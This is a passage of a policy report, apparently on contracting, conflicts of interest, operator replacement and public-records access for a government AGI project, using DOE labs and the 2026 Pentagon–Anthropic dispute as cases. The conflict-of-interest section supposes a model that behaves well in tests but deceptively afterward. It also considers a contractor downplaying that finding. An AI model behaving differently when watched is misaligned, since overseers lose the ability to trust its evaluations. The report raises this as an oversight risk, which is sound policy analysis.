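Sandia Corporation, which ran Sandia National Laboratories until 2017, was a wholly owned subsidiary of Lockheed Martin. Its contract was due to expire in September 2012, and its managers wanted the National Nuclear Security Administration to extend it without inviting other bidders. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in November 2014 that the laboratory had formed a team to pursue the extension and hired consultants, including a firm run by a former member of Congress. The team planned to reach Energy Secretary Steven Chu partly through his friends and former colleagues. Sandia charged the work to its operating contract, so the government paid for Lockheed Martin's subsidiary to lobby against opening the contract to competition.

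The federal Byrd Amendment prohibits companies from using appropriated money to lobby for a federal contract or an extension of one. In August 2015 Sandia Corporation agreed to pay about $4.8 million to settle the Justice Department's allegations that it had violated this law and the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for federal money. The settlement did not determine liability.

The payment was about a fifth of the fee Sandia's operator earned in one year. NNSA had extended the contract without competition. There is no proof that the lobbying won those extensions, and NNSA also needed time to prepare a competition. Still, a penalty this small would do little to deter a company weighing the same choice today.

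The conflict clause probably wouldn't have covered this. It mostly concerns what a contractor knows and sells, while Sandia's managers misused the laboratory's budget and their access to officials. The case is closest to impaired objectivity, because the people telling the government that extending the contract was in its interest worked for a company that would profit from the extension. Under the audit arrangement at the time, Sandia's internal auditors also did most of the annual checking of its costs.

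A frontier lab would have more to lobby about, including export controls, licensing and its rivals' access to chips. If its executives briefed a Senate committee on the government project and argued against a licensing bill on the same trip, an auditor would have trouble deciding whether the government or the lab should pay for it.

### Contracting in the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission deliberately gives companies a commercial interest in government research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a consortium whose members contribute computing power, technical expertise or AI tokens (prepaid use of a company's models) in return for access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. At least 24 organizations have signed memorandums of understanding, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company NVIDIA.

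The companies expect to make money eventually. An executive at the technology consultancy Thoughtworks said that companies invest first and "then the revenue will flow" (Host, 2026, *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*). In July 2026, for example, Google committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits for researchers.

Many of these arrangements may fall outside the ordinary conflict rules, which apply to contracts for goods and services. The government usually buys nothing under a memorandum of understanding. The department's Office of Science has also used "other transactions," flexible agreements that are exempt from most acquisition rules. Officials can write conflict terms into either kind of agreement, but they have to remember to do so each time. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has described the approach as skipping the long process in favor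 of "a business deal that works for industry and government."

The Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is one such deal. The department and the chip designer AMD announced Lux and a larger machine, Discovery, in October 2025 as a $1 billion partnership using public and private money. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at the laboratory, outlined the terms for Lux in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Oak Ridge is leasing Lux rather than buying it. The laboratory operates it and provides the data, space, power and cooling.

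The private partners therefore own the hardware, although employees of UT-Battelle, the laboratory's operating contractor, run it in a government building. When the partnership was announced, an Energy Department official told Reuters that the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and that both sides would share the computing power. Whoever uses the companies' share also benefits from a site that already has electricity and cooling, and AI developers struggle to find such sites.

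AMD gains a prominent customer for chips that compete with NVIDIA's. Scientists at Oak Ridge will adapt their software to those chips, which will probably make it easier for AMD to sell the laboratory its next machine. Some partnership agreements also let a company withhold jointly produced data from the public for a time.

None of this is necessarily improper. Under the proposed federal definitions, AMD's familiarity with the laboratory would probably count as a natural advantage. The situation could count as unequal access if AMD also learned of unpublished plans for the next purchase, or as biased ground rules if its engineers helped write the specifications. But the Department of Energy requires operating contractors to include the conflict clause only in larger subcontracts for advisory services, so a computer lease might well lack it.

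NVIDIA has a similar role at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, where it is helping to build two supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox.

### What shared investment buys

Supporters reply that the government couldn't afford this capability alone. IFP points out that industry has invested more than $100 billion in new data centers, while the Office of Science has a total budget of about $8 billion a year. The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would also build supercomputers, but the House signaled that it would not provide the extra money. Wright argues that the government won't design or build the biggest new machines, so it has to work with the companies that do.

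Shared investment can also be much faster. Oak Ridge asked for bids on Discovery in 2024 and expects delivery in 2028. The plan for Lux was to go from announcement to operation in about nine months. An AGI agency that bought its computers the usual way could receive chips that were already out of date.

This is a strong argument for leasing hardware. The laboratory can measure whether a computer works as promised, and if it doesn't, another company can supply the next one. The argument is weaker for donated services. Google's $40 million is about half a percent of the Office of Science's annual budget, so the department could have paid for the services itself. Donated credits also run out, and by then researchers may have built their work around one company's models. IFP supports the partnerships but wants them structured to give federal scientists the benefit of industry's resources and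 expertise, rather than simply handing public money, data and knowledge to companies.

In an AGI project, the government would also rely on the company to judge whether a model was safe. More private investment wouldn't make that judgment more reliable, and it would give the company more to lose from finding a model unsafe.

### A frontier lab with two sets of customers

If a frontier lab ran the government's AGI project while continuing to sell its own models, the most valuable information it gained would probably be technical. For example, a $2 billion government training run with a 1 percent fee would earn the lab $20 million. If the lab's engineers discovered a method during the run that reduced the computing needed for training by 10 percent, and the lab spent $10 billion a year training commercial models, the method could save it $1 billion a year, or fifty times the fee. The model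 clause might allow the lab to keep those savings.

The lab could also see information that its competitors were forced to provide. If the Hawley-Blumenthal bill became law, for instance, the Energy Department might ask the lab's experts to help examine rivals' code and model weights, since few officials could do it alone. Existing rules require contractors to protect other companies' proprietary information and use it only for the purpose they received it for. But an engineer can't forget what she learned from a rival's training code about which approaches worked, even if she never copies any of it.

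Biased ground rules could arise if the lab helped write federal safety tests. Its researchers might, in good faith, test for the dangers they knew best, which would also be the ones their own models handled best. If agencies then required every AI supplier to pass those tests, rivals would be at a disadvantage. The lab could defend its role as ordinary development work, which the conflict-of-interest rules treat leniently.

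Impaired objectivity would be the most dangerous of these conflicts. The project's staff might find that the government's model behaves well during tests but deceptively afterward, and trace the problem to a training method the company also used for its best-selling product. An honest report could force the company to withdraw that product, so managers might ask for more evidence or describe the result as peculiar to the government's model. Federal officials would find it hard to tell whether the managers were being cautious or stalling. Harris and Harris's plan to pay investors from the project's output would strengthen the incentive to play down such findings.

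Individual employees could have similar conflicts of interest. The Department of Energy's *970.0371-6 Incompatibility between regular duties and private interests* bars an operating contractor's employees from influencing decisions that affect the government if their personal interests may be incompatible with the government's. Many frontier lab researchers own shares in their employer, so a strict reading could disqualify most of the people who understand the model from deciding whether it is safe.

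### Comparing the remedies

A separate subsidiary would probably be the least disruptive option. Researchers could keep their jobs and shares, and work could begin as soon as the company had divided its staff and licensed its code to the new unit. Costs would be easier to trace, but the contractor's motives would change little, because the parent would still appoint the subsidiary's leaders and receive its profits. Sandia Corporation, for example, lobbied for its own contract while it was a separate subsidiary.

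A firewall would go further by keeping information and people on one side of a company from reaching the other. The FAR Council presents firewalls mainly as a remedy for unequal access to information, and they would not make a company's leaders more willing to report a flaw that threatened its sales. The lab would also need two teams of experts in the same subjects, which would use up scarce talent, and researchers might have to wait several months when moving between them. Each team would repeat some of the other's mistakes. A firewall could be dangerous if it prevented the government team from warning the commercial team about a shared flaw, so it would need an exception for safety problems.

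A ban on commercial sales would remove most of the conflict, but a leading lab would be unlikely to accept it. Defense companies faced a milder version of this choice between government work and their other business after Congress tightened conflict rules for major weapons programs in 2009. Northrop Grumman sold TASC, its government advisory business, for $1.65 billion that year and went on making weapons. A frontier lab would have even more reason to give up the government work, because its commercial business is worth far more. If the government imposed a ban anyway, it would have to compensate shareholders and persuade researchers to stay after their shares had lost much of their value. A more realistic ban might stop the company from selling anything derived from the project for a year or two. That would protect the government's lead, but researchers who wanted to see their work in use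 might leave.

The 2009 changes show that companies can adapt. Gallo reports that the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, says the changes produced a sizable number of systems engineering companies without such conflicts. The association is not neutral, because it wants its members to win work that now goes to FFRDCs.

A nonprofit operator would have no shareholders and no competing product. Universities and Battelle run most of the Energy Department's laboratories this way. But a nonprofit would still want to keep its contract, and it couldn't offer employees shares in a company that might double in value. It would also start without a frontier model, so it would have to license one from a lab or spend months, perhaps years, catching up. This option would lose the most talent and probably the most time, unless a ban on sales drove away a lab's whole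 staff.

The government could also have a frontier lab train the models and a nonprofit operate the site and run the safety tests. The lab's researchers could keep their shares, and the nonprofit would need far fewer experts than if it trained the models itself. Existing rules already require safeguards when a contractor evaluates its own offers or a competitor's, so a rival lab would be a poor choice of tester. The arrangement would add some delay before each major decision. It would also leave the company free to profit from methods it developed at public expense, unless the contract gave the government a share of the savings.

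## Replacing the contractor

If fee cuts and conflict rules don't change a contractor's behavior, the agency can hire another. Losing the contract usually hurts an operating contractor far more than losing a year's fee, because the company often has no other business. But the threat works only if another organization can take over. At a nuclear site, the new operator inherits the buildings and nearly all the staff, whereas a frontier lab that lost its contract might take its researchers, code and models with it.

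### How an operating contract ends

An operating contract typically has a base term of about five years, followed by option periods that only the government can exercise. The simplest way to end the contract is to decline an option and let the current period run out. The contracting officer doesn't have to prove fault, and the company has no claim to the unexercised option periods.

When the contract has no extension options left, the agency can open it to new bidders (a recompetition) or negotiate another term with the current operator. Under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials must review each M&O contract at least every five years and consider whether replacing the operator would meaningfully improve performance or cost. They must also consider how a change would affect the program, including its safety, and whether qualified companies would bid. Federal law generally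 requires competition in purchasing but has an exception for FFRDCs, so the agency can often keep an operator it likes.

The government can also end a contract early. Under the standard clause for contracts that repay the contractor's costs, it can terminate for convenience whenever it decides this is in its interest. It can terminate for default if the contractor fails to perform, or makes so little progress that it endangers the work, and doesn't fix the problem within ten days of a formal notice. In both cases, the government still repays the allowable costs of work already done. A contractor in default loses more of its fee, and the default counts against it when it competes for later contracts.

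If a judge later finds there was no default, the clause treats the termination as one for convenience. An agency gains little by proving default against a laboratory operator, because the operator has few assets and the government was already paying its bills.

### What changes in a handover

The last handover at Los Alamos took almost three years. NNSA announced in December 2015 that it would compete the contract, published its final request for proposals in October 2017 and chose Triad in June 2018. Triad took over that November. Bidders for a laboratory name the director and other senior managers they would install, and the choice depends heavily on those people. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, and the protest normally puts the new contract on hold for up to 100 days while GAO decides.

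The incoming managers work alongside the outgoing ones during the transition, which usually lasts a few months. They check the inventories and the condition of the buildings, and take over the subcontracts, permits and pension plans. The new operator offers jobs to nearly everyone below the top level, so an engineer might keep the same desk, supervisor and security clearance while her employer changes.

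The government keeps its expertise this way, but it also keeps most of the habits that led to the change. A new director can try to reassure technicians who are afraid to report problems, but their immediate supervisors will mostly be the people they were afraid of before.

An operator can also leave by choice, as AT&T did at Sandia in 1993, according to the National Research Council.

### Brookhaven in 1997

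The Energy Department has seldom dismissed a laboratory operator in the middle of a contract. The best-known case is its dismissal of Associated Universities, a nonprofit that had run Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island since 1947. In early 1997 the laboratory disclosed that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had leaked into the groundwater from a pool holding spent reactor fuel. The leak had probably lasted for years. Tritium levels in some samples far exceeded the federal limit for drinking water, although the contamination had not reached anyone's supply.

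The laboratory had agreed years earlier to install monitoring wells near the reactor but treated them as a low priority. On May 1, Energy Secretary Federico Peña announced that he would end the contract. He was responding as much to a collapse in public trust as to the tritium, which posed little danger to health. GAO later found that federal staff at the site shared the blame because they had not made the laboratory keep its promises.

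Brookhaven Science Associates, formed by Stony Brook University and Battelle, took over in March 1998, ten months after Peña's announcement. The department can evidently replace an operator fairly quickly when a Secretary is determined to. Most of the scientists stayed, but the reactor never restarted.

### The competitions Congress ordered

In 2003, Congress used the Energy Department's annual spending law to require competition for the contracts to run Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley, Argonne and Ames, none of which had been opened to competition in more than 50 years. After the competitions, the University of California, the University of Chicago and Iowa State University still had a role at every laboratory they had run. The main change was at the two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, where the University of California took on industrial partners.

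In December 2005, a team led by the University of California and Bechtel beat Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas for the Los Alamos contract. After the 2014 waste accident, the team's company lost the extra contract years it needed to continue, so NNSA opened the contract to bids again. The University of California won as part of Triad, and Bechtel, bidding with Purdue University, lost. The available fee had risen more than sixfold with the industrial partners, and it fell sharply under Triad.

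The University of California kept a role in running the laboratory through two competitions that followed failures under its management. Its name probably helps with recruiting, and officials may consider a team with no experience at the site a greater risk.

Other sites show a similar pattern:

| Site and year of award | Previous operator's main owners | New operator's main owners | Who stayed |
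|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 1997 | Associated Universities | Stony Brook, Battelle | Neither lead institution was new to research, but the operator changed completely |
| Los Alamos, 2005 | University of California | University of California, Bechtel and two others | University of California |
| Livermore, 2007 | University of California | University of California, Bechtel and others | University of California |
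| Y-12 and Pantex, 2013 | Babcock & Wilcox, Bechtel; also Honeywell at Pantex | Bechtel, Lockheed Martin, ATK, SOC | Bechtel |
| Sandia, 2016 | Lockheed Martin | Honeywell | None |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | University of California, Bechtel and two others | University of California, Texas A&M, Battelle | University of California |
| Pantex, 2024 | Bechtel, SOC and others | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M | SOC |
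| Fermilab, 2024 | University of Chicago, Universities Research Association | The same two, with Amentum and Longenecker | Both |

In six of the eight cases, the old and new operators shared at least one owner. Dismissal is a weaker threat to a university or an engineering company than to the joint venture it belongs to, because the university or company can form another venture and bid again.

### Y-12 and Pantex

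NNSA expected to save more than $3 billion over ten years by putting Y-12 and Pantex under one contract. In January 2013 it chose Consolidated Nuclear Security, a company led by Bechtel. Two losing teams protested, and GAO sided with them that April because NNSA had not properly evaluated the savings each bidder promised. NNSA redid the evaluation and chose the same company, and GAO rejected another protest. Consolidated Nuclear Security took over in July 2014, 18 months after the original award.

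The next competition failed altogether. In November 2021, NNSA awarded the joint contract, worth up to $28 billion, to a company owned by Fluor and Amentum. Losing bidders protested again. In May 2022, NNSA canceled the award and decided to contract for each site separately, so Consolidated Nuclear Security continued to run both. In June 2024, NNSA chose PanTeXas Deterrence to run Pantex and kept Consolidated Nuclear Security at Y-12 under contract extensions.

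An operator can therefore stay for years after the agency has picked its successor. Protests can uncover real errors, and GAO found one in 2013. But each delay earned the incumbent more fees, and staff at both plants spent years not knowing who would employ them.

### Fermilab and the contracts open in 2026

Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, had struggled with rising costs on its main neutrino experiment and weak marks for management. The Energy Department put the contract up for bid, and a new company, Fermi Forward Discovery Group, took over on January 1, 2025. The University of Chicago and the Universities Research Association owned the old operator and also lead the new one. They added Amentum and Longenecker & Associates, which have more experience running industrial and nuclear sites. The laboratory's director stepped down within weeks.

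The department has not required a similar contest everywhere. In July 2026 it signed a new five-year contract that keeps UChicago Argonne as Argonne's operator from October 1 (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). The University of Chicago has managed Argonne since 1946.

The competitions that did begin in 2026 are smaller. In September the department started one for the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (Jamison, 2026, *DOE Opens Competition for ORISE Management Contract*). It had already released a draft request for proposals for a laboratory that analyzes tank waste at Hanford (Vance, 2026, *DOE Releases Draft RFP for Hanford 222-S Laboratory Procurement*).

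NNSA will soon face larger decisions. It has used its last option with Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, whose contract now runs to September 30, 2027 (Bennet 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). At Los Alamos, Triad's final option ends in October 2028. If the next competition there takes as long as the last one, NNSA is already a little late in starting it.

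### Whether a new operator does better

Los Alamos is the strongest evidence against expecting much from a new contractor. Officials brought in industrial partners after years of security and safety failures, and eight years later the laboratory packed the drum that closed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. Nobody knows whether the university would have done better alone, but the change clearly didn't fix the laboratory's management problems.

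The new contracts may not have made matters much worse, either. The National Research Council did not blame them for the laboratories' main problems, since Sandia had many of the same problems without changing its operator. By the same logic, reversing the changes would not have solved those problems.

Comparing performance before and after a handover can also mislead. Agencies tend to put a contract up for bid after an unusually bad period, and the next few years would often look better even under the old management. Sandia's high rating under Honeywell is weak evidence that changing contractors helped, because Lockheed Martin had not lost the contract over a disaster and most NNSA sites get similar scores.

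The costs are easier to see. The council's committee estimated the added cost at Los Alamos and Livermore to be on the order of $100 million a year. Fees rose, the government had to contribute $30 million to the pension funds at each laboratory, and the company at Los Alamos owed a New Mexico tax that the university, as a public body, had not paid. For Livermore, the committee estimated $70 million, while the laboratory's director, George Miller, estimated $130 million. Those figures equal about 6 and 11 percent of what the Energy Department gave Livermore for science and engineering in fiscal 2010.

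These totals probably overstate the loss to the public. The tax went to New Mexico, and the federal site office at Livermore said that lower payments into the University of California's pension system significantly offset the increases. But those savings went to the government, so the laboratory still had less to spend on research. None of these figures includes what the bidders and the agency spent on the competitions.

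Supporters of competition can fairly answer that the threat of replacement matters even when the incumbent wins. Without that threat, the University of Chicago might not have brought new partners to Fermilab. Changing the form of a contract has also had mixed results. Law360's *GAO Finds Flaws With DOE's Nuclear Cleanup Contract Model* reports that a new model for cleanup work did not consistently make costs more reliable or cleanup faster. Competition probably works best on faults that senior managers can fix, such as poor control of a construction project, and worst on a shortage of money or a culture of silence.

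### What the government could keep

A nuclear laboratory can keep operating after losing its contractor because nearly everything it needs remains on the site. Whether the same would be true of an AGI project would depend on the type of contract.

| Asset | GOCO with an M&O contract | Ordinary service contract |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | The government keeps the machines it owns; a lease decides the rest | The company or its cloud provider keeps them |
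| Weights trained with project money | The government would probably own them and could demand a copy | Depends on who paid and whether the contract required delivery |
| Models and code the lab brought with it | The government may get a limited license | The company keeps them; the government's license may end with the contract |
| Staff | A new operator can offer them jobs, but so can the old one | They stay with the company unless they choose to leave |
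| Know-how | Remains only in written records and in the people who transfer | Mostly leaves with the company |

The Energy Department's standard data clause for M&O contracts gives the government ownership of the technical data and software that the contractor first produces under the contract. When the contract ends, officials can direct the contractor to hand over that material, along with the data and software it specifically used in the work. The contractor can keep its own copy, so dismissing a lab would not make it delete what it had produced.

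The clause gives the government weaker rights in trade secrets and software that a company developed at private expense. The government can use them under a license, but it must protect them and can share them with other contractors only under restrictions. These exceptions cover little of a weapons laboratory's work, but they could cover the most valuable parts of an AGI project, because a frontier lab would bring years of privately funded code and perhaps a finished model.

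Under an ordinary defense contract, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development. If public money paid for all of it, the government gets unlimited rights, which let it use the material for any purpose and give it to anyone. If both sides paid, the government generally gets "government purpose rights" for five years, which let it bring in another contractor for government work but not for commercial sales. The government gets much narrower rights to software the company developed entirely with its own money. For a commercial product, it normally accepts the license other customers get, if that license is consistent with federal law.

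Suppose a lab spends $5 billion of its own money on a base model, and the government then pays $500 million to train it further for military planning. The lab could argue that the base model remains private and that the government paid only for the changes. But further training can alter every weight in the model, and a file of the changes would be useless without the original weights. Defense rules try to judge funding separately for each component, which works better for an aircraft than for a neural network.

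The legal classification of the weights is also uncertain. They are recorded information, so they should count as data, but the rules define software mainly as instructions for a computer and treat databases separately. A contract could avoid this question by stating who owns the weights, the training code and the records of each run.

The government can have the right to use data without having a copy of it. An agency that has unlimited rights in a model but never ordered delivery would have to demand a copy from a company it had just dismissed. It would be much safer to have the contractor continually deliver copies to federal storage during the project.

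Staff could be the hardest asset to keep. Weapons designers at Los Alamos have few other places to do that work, so most accept the new operator's offer when the contract changes hands. Frontier AI researchers would have offers from rival companies, and their old employer could move them to its commercial business and let them keep their unvested shares. Standard federal clauses can require a departing contractor to let its successor interview employees and to release those who want to move, but employees can still refuse to move.

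### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to find out how easily it could drop a frontier lab. It had begun using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon bought access to a private model as an ordinary customer, without the government ownership that defines a GOCO.

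Anthropic's contract terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

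In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said the two categories, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, had considerable gray areas. The official said the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and thought mass surveillance could violate civil rights. Another argument was that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate AI, so a use could be lawful simply because Congress had not considered it.

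Both sides had a reasonable case, and a customer and supplier who disagree about terms can normally part ways. One official said that replacing Anthropic would have to be "orderly." But Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cites a source who said senior defense officials had welcomed the chance for a public fight.

On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from any commercial activity with it. He also allowed six months to move its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The ban went far beyond ending a contract, since a company that made aircraft parts for the Pentagon could have had to stop using Claude in its payroll office.

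The Defense Department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, as Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out. Instead it used supply-chain laws. Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each based on a different statute, and challenged the supply-chain risk designations separately. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* identifies one statute as specific to the Defense Department and the other as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

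### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, calling the government's written justification "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her final order permanently blocked the measures at issue in that case but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a customer can reject a supplier's terms, but the government can't use other powers to punish the supplier for refusing or for criticizing it in public.

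The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, upholding the second designation 2 to 1 on September 25 after refusing in April to suspend it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it.

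On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

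The appeals ruling could matter more to an AGI contractor than any termination clause. If it stands, a lab that refuses on principle to allow a particular use risks a security designation as well as the loss of its contract. That would give the government more leverage in a dispute, but it would also give labs a reason to avoid government work, or to keep quiet about a use they thought was dangerous.

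### How long it took to stop

On March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by early September. The United States had gone to war with Iran a week earlier, and *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites sources who said the military was still using Claude in the war. The Cairo Review notes that press reports in early June described the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, using Anthropic's more capable model Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

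On September 10, after the deadline, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the work on Maven, a system that analyzes intelligence and helps identify targets, had moved months before (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources disagreed, saying the military was using Claude for such work, including operations against Iran, until early October (吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting). A former defense official told the BBC that these systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one is painful.

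The Pentagon then confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, as BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported. Stopping took about seven months, and the Pentagon missed its own deadline by about a month. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had an incentive to describe the change as a success, and there is little independent evidence about how well the replacements perform.

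Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of what happened with Anthropic. The Pentagon could recover because OpenAI, Google and xAI had competitive models to sell. A national AGI project that merged the leading labs would remove those alternatives. If the merged company then refused an order or hid a failure, officials might have nobody to replace it with.

If the Pentagon had owned the weights, it could have kept running its existing version of Claude on government computers while it looked for another supplier, and no company could have changed that copy without access to it. But a model's refusals come partly from its training, so officials who wanted different behavior would still have needed people who could retrain it. Without updates, the model would also have fallen behind newer ones within months.

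An AGI agency could test each year whether it could replace its contractor. It would give a second team the stored weights, code and records, and ask the team to run the model, repeat a short stretch of training and fix a planted fault without the contractor's help. If the team failed, officials would know what was missing while the contractor still had a duty to supply it. The second team would cost money and need some first-rate researchers, but without it the agency might be unable to use its right to dismiss the contractor.

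## Public records held by the contractor

People outside the government need to read some of the project's records to judge how an agency supervises a contractor. Their main legal tool is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that lets anyone request records from a federal agency. At a contractor-run site, many of the records are on the contractor's servers, and FOIA may not cover records held there.

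### A request that stopped at the contractor

In September 2025, the Energy Department's Idaho office refused a request for Idaho National Laboratory documents. The requester wanted only the title page, the headers and footers, and details such as the document number and creation date, and offered to have the main text of every page blacked out. The office concluded that the records belonged to Battelle Energy Alliance, the company that runs the laboratory, according to a Department of Energy (2026) appeal decision.

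Such a request goes to a FOIA officer at headquarters or in the field, who normally has 20 working days to respond. The officer looks for the document in federal files and, if it isn't there, checks the contract to see who owns the contractor's copy. If the government owns it, the department generally treats the document as open to requests, but if the contractor does, the officer replies that no agency record exists. The officer doesn't have to consider how much the document matters to the public in either case. The requester can appeal to the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals and then sue in federal court.

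### Why the law covers only agency records

The act lets courts order the release of "agency records" but does not define the term. The leading case on records in private hands is the Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). Private doctors had used about $15 million in federal grants to compare treatments for diabetes, and had linked two common drugs to heart disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on the study when it proposed warning labels. Doctors who doubted the findings asked for the raw data, some 55 million records on more than 1,000 patients. The agency that paid for the study had the right to inspect the data and to take permanent custody of it, but had never used either right.

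The Court ruled 7 to 2 in *Forsham* that these were not agency records. The act covers records an agency has "in fact obtained," not those it could have obtained. Ordering the agency to get the data would in effect make it create a record, which the act does not require. In a 2016 Department of Energy appeal, a requester argued that NNSA should obtain documents from Los Alamos because the contract let it inspect the laboratory's records, but that argument is hard to sustain under *Forsham*.

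The funding agency had also hired an outside society to check the diabetes study. The society read some of the raw data but sent the agency only a report, so the data stayed private. The FDA later copied a small sample for its own audit, and the critics saw that sample. An AGI agency that hired a group such as METR to examine training logs could likewise receive the conclusions without obtaining the logs.

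Justice William Brennan dissented. He thought public access should depend on how important a record was to understanding a government decision, and how closely the agency was tied to its creation. He wrote that secrecy was just as harmful "within private organizations serving agencies." His test would open more records, but he admitted that it drew no clear line, and officials would have to argue over every request.

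*Forsham* concerned a grant, and the majority noted that Congress requires a procurement contract when the government buys something for its own use. Contractors' records can therefore be more likely than grantees' records to count as agency records. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Washington held that survey data on a contractor's computer tapes were agency records, because the health department had ordered the data, controlled their use and planned to take possession of them.

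The current test for an agency record comes from the Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), which concerned a publisher's request for court decisions the Justice Department had received in tax cases. The agency must have created or obtained the record and must control it when the request arrives, meaning that the record came into its possession in the legitimate conduct of its duties. If the agency claims that something is not an agency record, it has to prove it. Control usually decides whether contractors' files qualify, and Sekera (2017) quotes a Justice Department manual that calls it "the predominant consideration."

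Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 2007 to cover records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management." The Department of Justice's *Treatment of Agency Records Maintained For an Agency By a Government Contractor* interprets the amendment as a clarification that does not change earlier case law. If an AGI agency paid a cloud company to store its officials' email, the email would still be subject to requests under the act. The amendment would not cover training logs that a lab kept for its own use.

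Model weights might not count as records. In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), a requester sought video-conferencing software that Sandia National Laboratories had created and its operator owned. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the software was not an agency record, partly because it revealed nothing about how the department made decisions. A judge could view a trained model the same way, although the instructions that officials approved for it would reveal a good deal about their decisions.

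### Who owns the records at a nuclear site

The Energy Department deals with much of this by contract. Under the standard clause for M&O contracts, the Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), everything the contractor acquires or generates in doing the work belongs to the government, apart from five categories that belong to the contractor:

- **Employment records**, including pay, medical and drug-testing files, employee concerns, and confidential investigations of employees.
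- **Corporate records**, meaning confidential financial information, internal governance records, and correspondence with the company's offices away from the site.
- **Purchasing records**, except for some that another clause gives to the government.
- **Legal records**, such as legal opinions and litigation files.
- **Technology-transfer records**, including license agreements, many patent files and protected information from joint research with companies.

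A Department of Energy (2022) regulation opens government-owned records to the public, even if only the contractor has a copy. This goes further than *Forsham* requires. The Department of Energy's *Public inspection in an electronic format and policy on contractor records* shows that this policy was still in force in December 2025.

The list of exceptions is easy to change. In November 2024 the department accidentally deleted four of the five categories while revising its rules, and for nearly seven months the published clause listed only employment records as the contractor's. The Department of Energy (2025) restored the other four in July 2025 and explained that the deletion had left it unclear whether those documents were federal records. Contracting officers also don't have to grant the exceptions, because under the accompanying rule, the Department of Energy's *Access to and ownership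 of records*, they "may agree" to let the contractor own these categories. An AGI agency using the same rules could therefore insist on a shorter list.

In practice, many requests fail because of the exceptions. In a Department of Energy (2019) decision, the appeals office acknowledged that agency records can exist outside government buildings, but it upheld the refusal of a records request involving Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The requester had complained that the laboratory never advertised the job of communications director.

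A copy in federal files can be an agency record even when the contractor owns the original. The law firm DLA Piper asked for a technology license that Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, had granted to another company. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge office refused, saying that Battelle owned any such records. The firm won its first appeal, according to the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of DLA Piper LLP* (2021). The office then searched the department's own records at the laboratory, found nothing and refused again. The firm appealed a second time (Department of Energy, 2022).

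### Trade secrets and classified information

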